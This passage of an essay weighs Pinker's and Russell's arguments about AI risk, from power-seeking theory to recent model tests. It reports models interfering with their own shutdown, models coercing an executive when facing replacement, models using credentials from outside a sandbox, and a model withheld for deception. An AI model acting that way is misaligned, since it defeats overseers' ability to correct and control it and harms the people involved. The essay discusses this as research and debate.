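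Turner later criticized his own approach. In a May 2023 note at the top of his companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Reward changes how a system behaves, but the trained system isn't necessarily trying to get reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli had already extended the theory to decision-makers that are far from optimal. They found the same tendency to seek power wherever changing a system's settings can redirect it to different outcomes.

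In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, would probably choose if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires. If Sia has just two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever they are. With more options, or a series of choices, he found that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and he judged Bostrom's thesis "mostly false".

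Gallow's most useful point is that something can be worth having but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. These are good objections to Muehlhauser's "almost any" and to Russell's "any sufficiently capable" system.

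Gallow also argues that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she is more likely to play if her desires are random. The example is valid but contrived. In other cases, an agent usually has more choices if it stays alive, since shutdown leaves it with none. On that point, Gallow's result is close to Turner's.

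Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require it. Even if they are right, a machine that picks actions by how well they serve its present goal could still resist having that goal changed.

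Other assessments are mixed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, since one cannot always say which of two options gives more power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to results such as Turner's. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which machines would not only often find power useful but would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The paper argues that none of the leading defences establishes this version.

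Russell's premise holds in a weaker form. Many tasks would give a capable machine some reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, but the strength of that reason depends on the task. A machine with one errand has little to gain from a larger computer, compared with one that has to increase a company's profits for years. Engineers do not choose objectives at random, so neither Turner's equal counting of objectives nor Gallow's random desires can show how strong the reason would be in practice.

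A slightly wrong objective could also lead a machine to value power for its own sake, though Pinker was right that intelligence alone does not do this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how. To illustrate, suppose reaching the final goal earns 100 points but is followed by about 1,000 steps that earn nothing, an average of roughly 0.1 points a step. If the designer's objective mistakenly gives 0.2 points a step for holding the means to that goal, a machine that maximises its average score will hold on to the means and never pursue the goal.

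### Russell's remedy

Russell wanted the field to change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to nuclear fusion, where containment is part of the research itself. He thought even fairly unintelligent systems would need such work if they were to operate among people. He did not ask for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and misdirected. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, Russell has said since the 1990s that a fairly simple change in approach would reduce the risk from AI and make the most of its benefits.

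To prove that a machine is aligned with human values, one must state those values precisely. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a utility function cannot do this, partly because some values have no common measure. For example, a woman may be unable to rank a job as a musician against a job as a lawyer. If the two had equal utility for her, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make her prefer that job. Often it does not, so assigning each job a single number cannot describe what she values.

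Learning values from behaviour is also difficult. Researchers commonly assume that people make better choices more often than worse ones, according to the formula

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, U is her utility function, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. But people's mistakes are not just random noise. They misjudge small probabilities, for instance, and are swayed by how somebody words a question. A machine that ignores this may take an error for a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows how bad the problem can be: without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits a person who is pursuing her preferences and one who is systematically acting against them.

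This objection strengthens Russell's first premise, since a designer will find it even harder to write down the right utility function if there isn't one. It weakens his remedy as he stated it in 2014. It also bears on his second premise, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that advanced AI has to maximise expected utility. They prefer many systems with limited roles, each following standards that the people concerned have agreed on. In the water example, the town and the factory could agree on a limit of 20 units without working out the utility of everything else, and an engineer might be able to prove that the controller obeys it. The limit would not protect anything that both the town and the factory had forgotten to mention.

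## Where Pinker and Russell part, and what has been learned since

In 2015 Pinker gave only a few lines to the worry that a machine might pursue one goal and disregard another. He returned to it in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress. The argument appears in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the book in Popular Science.

### Whether a machine would do harm to finish its task

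People who worry about AI often use examples such as a machine that floods a town because it has to keep the water behind a dam at a set level, or one that makes paper clips out of people's bodies. Pinker called these stories "self-refuting" because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what its owners meant. The ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, he wrote, "is intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install.

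This does not fit well with his 2014 comment, which treated intelligence as the ability to find means, with goals coming from outside it. By that definition, a machine that floods a town efficiently is intelligent. Pinker can choose a richer definition that excludes the machine, but it would be just as dangerous. His point about language is better, because a machine that can follow a conversation can usually infer that a dam's owner does not want a flood. But it may not act on that inference, just as a tax lawyer who understands what the legislature intended may still exploit a gap in the wording.

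Pinker and Russell debated this in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. Pinker agreed that a powerful optimiser with one goal would be dangerous, but thought nobody would build one, since even simple products serve several goals. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

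Russell called the number of goals a red herring. A machine with several goals has to trade them off against each other, and this gives it a single ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case, each goal i has a score and a weight, and the machine adds them up:

$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u_i(o)$$

His argument about omitted variables then applies to whatever the sum leaves out. He said that even a sum with a thousand terms probably omits a million more that nobody thought of. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A change in the sky's colour is a realistic example, because one proposal for cooling the planet, spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, would make the sky whiter.

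Pinker also rejected the idea that a machine must protect itself to finish its task. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. But such a phone does not plan, so it does not pursue survival as a means to a goal. The bee is a better example because it shows that survival need not come first. Natural selection shaped bees to give up their lives when doing so protects the colony. Similarly, a machine might accept shutdown once its task is done but resist it before then.

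In 2022 Pinker was still criticising people who expect an intelligent tool to develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". He had heard of instrumental convergence and thought it was a fallacy, as the podcast shows, although a reader of Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) guessed that he hadn't.

By 2020 Russell had changed his remedy. He now thought that giving a machine a fixed objective, however long the list of goals, was "a completely broken way to design AI systems", and he wanted machines designed to be uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two others, gives the reason. Suppose a machine has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the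 machine waits and lets her decide, she will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine's confidence rises. At 95% confidence, going ahead is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5, so a few mistakes by the owner could make going ahead the better choice. Another difficulty, which Russell mentioned in the podcast, is that people's preferences change, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them.

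### What tests on AI models have found

Pinker wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Since then, researchers have set up situations in which a model might make such a move.

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested thirteen language models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Each model worked through simple problems and was told partway that its computer was about to shut down. It could allow the shutdown or interfere with it. Over more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes interfered, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

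Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had objected to Palisade's early results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and might have guessed wrong about which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that shutdown came first, the models they tested complied every time. Palisade's larger study also found that wording matters a great deal. But ambiguity cannot easily explain a very high rate of interference when models are explicitly told not to interfere.

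Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a harsher test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In some runs the firm's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, in others the firm was about to replace the model, and in some neither was true. Models from every company sometimes harmed the firm or its staff when they faced a conflict or replacement. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce an executive in 96% of runs. The models almost never misbehaved when they faced neither.

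The scenario left the model few ways to achieve its goals without misbehaving, and it read somewhat like a thriller. Claude Opus 4 may have recognized it as artificial. The model misbehaved in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues knew of no cases of such misbehavior in real use.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported results from testing models for misbehaviour in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it had weakened on purpose. According to Help Net Security's article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested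 than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

It is hard to say how much of this is instrumental reasoning. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its problems is behaving as Russell's argument predicts. But it might instead have learned a habit of getting past obstacles because its training rewarded finished work, without reasoning about its survival. That habit could be just as harmful, but better training might remove it more easily.

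A third explanation is that the models learned such motives from human writing. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation, for instance by telling the model that it would never run again. Being told this does not affect whether the problems get finished, so a model whose only goal was to finish them should ignore it, whereas a person, like most computers in fiction, would not.

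If this explanation is right, Pinker's point about human psychology needs revising. In contrasting evolved minds with designed ones, he assumed that designers choose a machine's goals, but nobody designs a language model's motives piece by piece. Engineers first train the model to predict an enormous amount of text written by humans, the evolved primates he described. Pinker would still be right that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate, but he would be wrong to expect a machine to lack that wish merely because it did not evolve.

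### Whether engineers have time to correct mistakes

Pinker thinks people who warn about AI leave out the engineers. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he accused Russell of a "two-step" of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announcing that it must have safeguards. In *Tech Prophecy*, he wrote that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% from their early twentieth-century peaks because governments and engineers had learned from the statistics.

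Russell answered in the podcast that safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design can fail. A nuclear engineer who asks what happens if molten sodium meets water is not against electricity. It would be odd to call her warning unnecessary just because somebody later acted on it.

Russell also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. A powerful AI system is harder to test than a chip, because the result depends on how the whole world responds to it.

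Russell's best example was Facebook. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. Asked why, he said it had been the wrong objective. Competent engineers had deployed a bad objective worldwide, which supports Russell, but they had also replaced it, as Pinker would expect. They were able to replace it because the system couldn't stop them.

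How much time engineers have depends on the pace of progress, which Pinker has judged poorly. In 2018 he wrote that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work. DeepMind and OpenAI already had that aim. In *Tech Prophecy* he described AI systems as limited to problems that need no step-by-step or abstract reasoning. In the 2022 exchange, as Aaronson recalls, Pinker was more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

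The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed this record in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). One of the blunders was a model's failure to add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, in November 2026. That result seems to count against Pinker's "hype-defyingly slow" progress, and equally against Brooks's lizard and Kelly's decades of preparation.

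Russell did not foresee it either. In 2020 he told Pinker that deep learning would stall unless researchers brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge, and Pinker said that in some ways it already had. Russell expected superintelligence by the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. This mistake weakens his argument less than Pinker's, because faster progress leaves less time to learn from small accidents.

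One of Pinker's reasons for expecting slow progress is still good. He argued that knowledge of the world comes from testing ideas against reality, and that faster computers cannot speed up those tests. The advances in mathematics do not refute him, because a proof about prime numbers needs no experiments. A machine would still need factories, materials and workers to make better chips. His related claim, that each AI system is an "idiot savant" confined to its own problems, now looks weaker. As Alexander points out, the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

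Ordinary correction has had some success even at this pace, as with the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive. Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time". Pinker could call this the safety culture at work. But it depends on tests that catch the problem, and tests are less reliable when a model recognises them.

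### How likely a disaster has to be

In 2020 Pinker and Russell were closer on the odds of catastrophe than their tone suggested. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or learn to make it safe. But he disputed that people could do either if nobody discussed the danger.

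Pinker objected to the argument that extinction is so bad that any probability above zero justifies any expense to prevent it. By that logic, he said, people should take steps against toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea.

Pinker's objection is sound if one takes Russell's 2014 phrase, "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", literally. But the case for working on AI safety does not need infinite stakes. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% and a research programme would reduce it by a thousandth, to 0.999%. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average. If the chance is one in a billion, the same proportional reduction would save less than a hundredth of a life.

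Pinker's multiplied improbabilities show that any one detailed story is unlikely. This is a fair criticism of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote and that Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In one of its endings an AI waits until people trust it, makes the world rich and then kills nearly everyone within hours. But the total risk includes every route to disaster. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one would be

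$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Ten routes with a one-in-a-million chance each would add up to only a one-in-100,000 chance, so listing more stories does not settle the matter either.

Nobody has a good way to measure these probabilities. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026), a satire on the dispute. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own estimate, "infinitesimal". In 2018 he took comfort in the claim that most AI experts were not seriously worried. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026), found that over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.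 Their guesses may be wrong, but Pinker can no longer cite most AI researchers in support of his view.

Pinker also thinks the worry itself does harm, by drawing clever people away from work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and perhaps by making others give up. In an essay on the dangers of worrying about apocalypse, he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The survey does not show that their pessimism caused this attitude. His stronger example is fear of nuclear power, which kept some countries burning coal. Russell draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power, arguing that the industry lost public trust because it had not taken accidents seriously enough.

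Pinker's views have changed less than the technology has. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that such contests reward zingers. He repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", though the letter's subtitle says that the dangers of AI are real. According to Robbins, Pinker's November essay favours regulation and liability for harm but not a ban.

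Russell has become more worried. In June 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). That autumn he said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports. The term had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

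Russell's view of regulation has also changed since 2014, when he opposed regulating basic research. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, and that July he urged the US Senate to regulate AI. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These measures target the building of particular machines, so he may still oppose controls on basic research, but he now wants governments to stop companies that go ahead without adequate safety measures.
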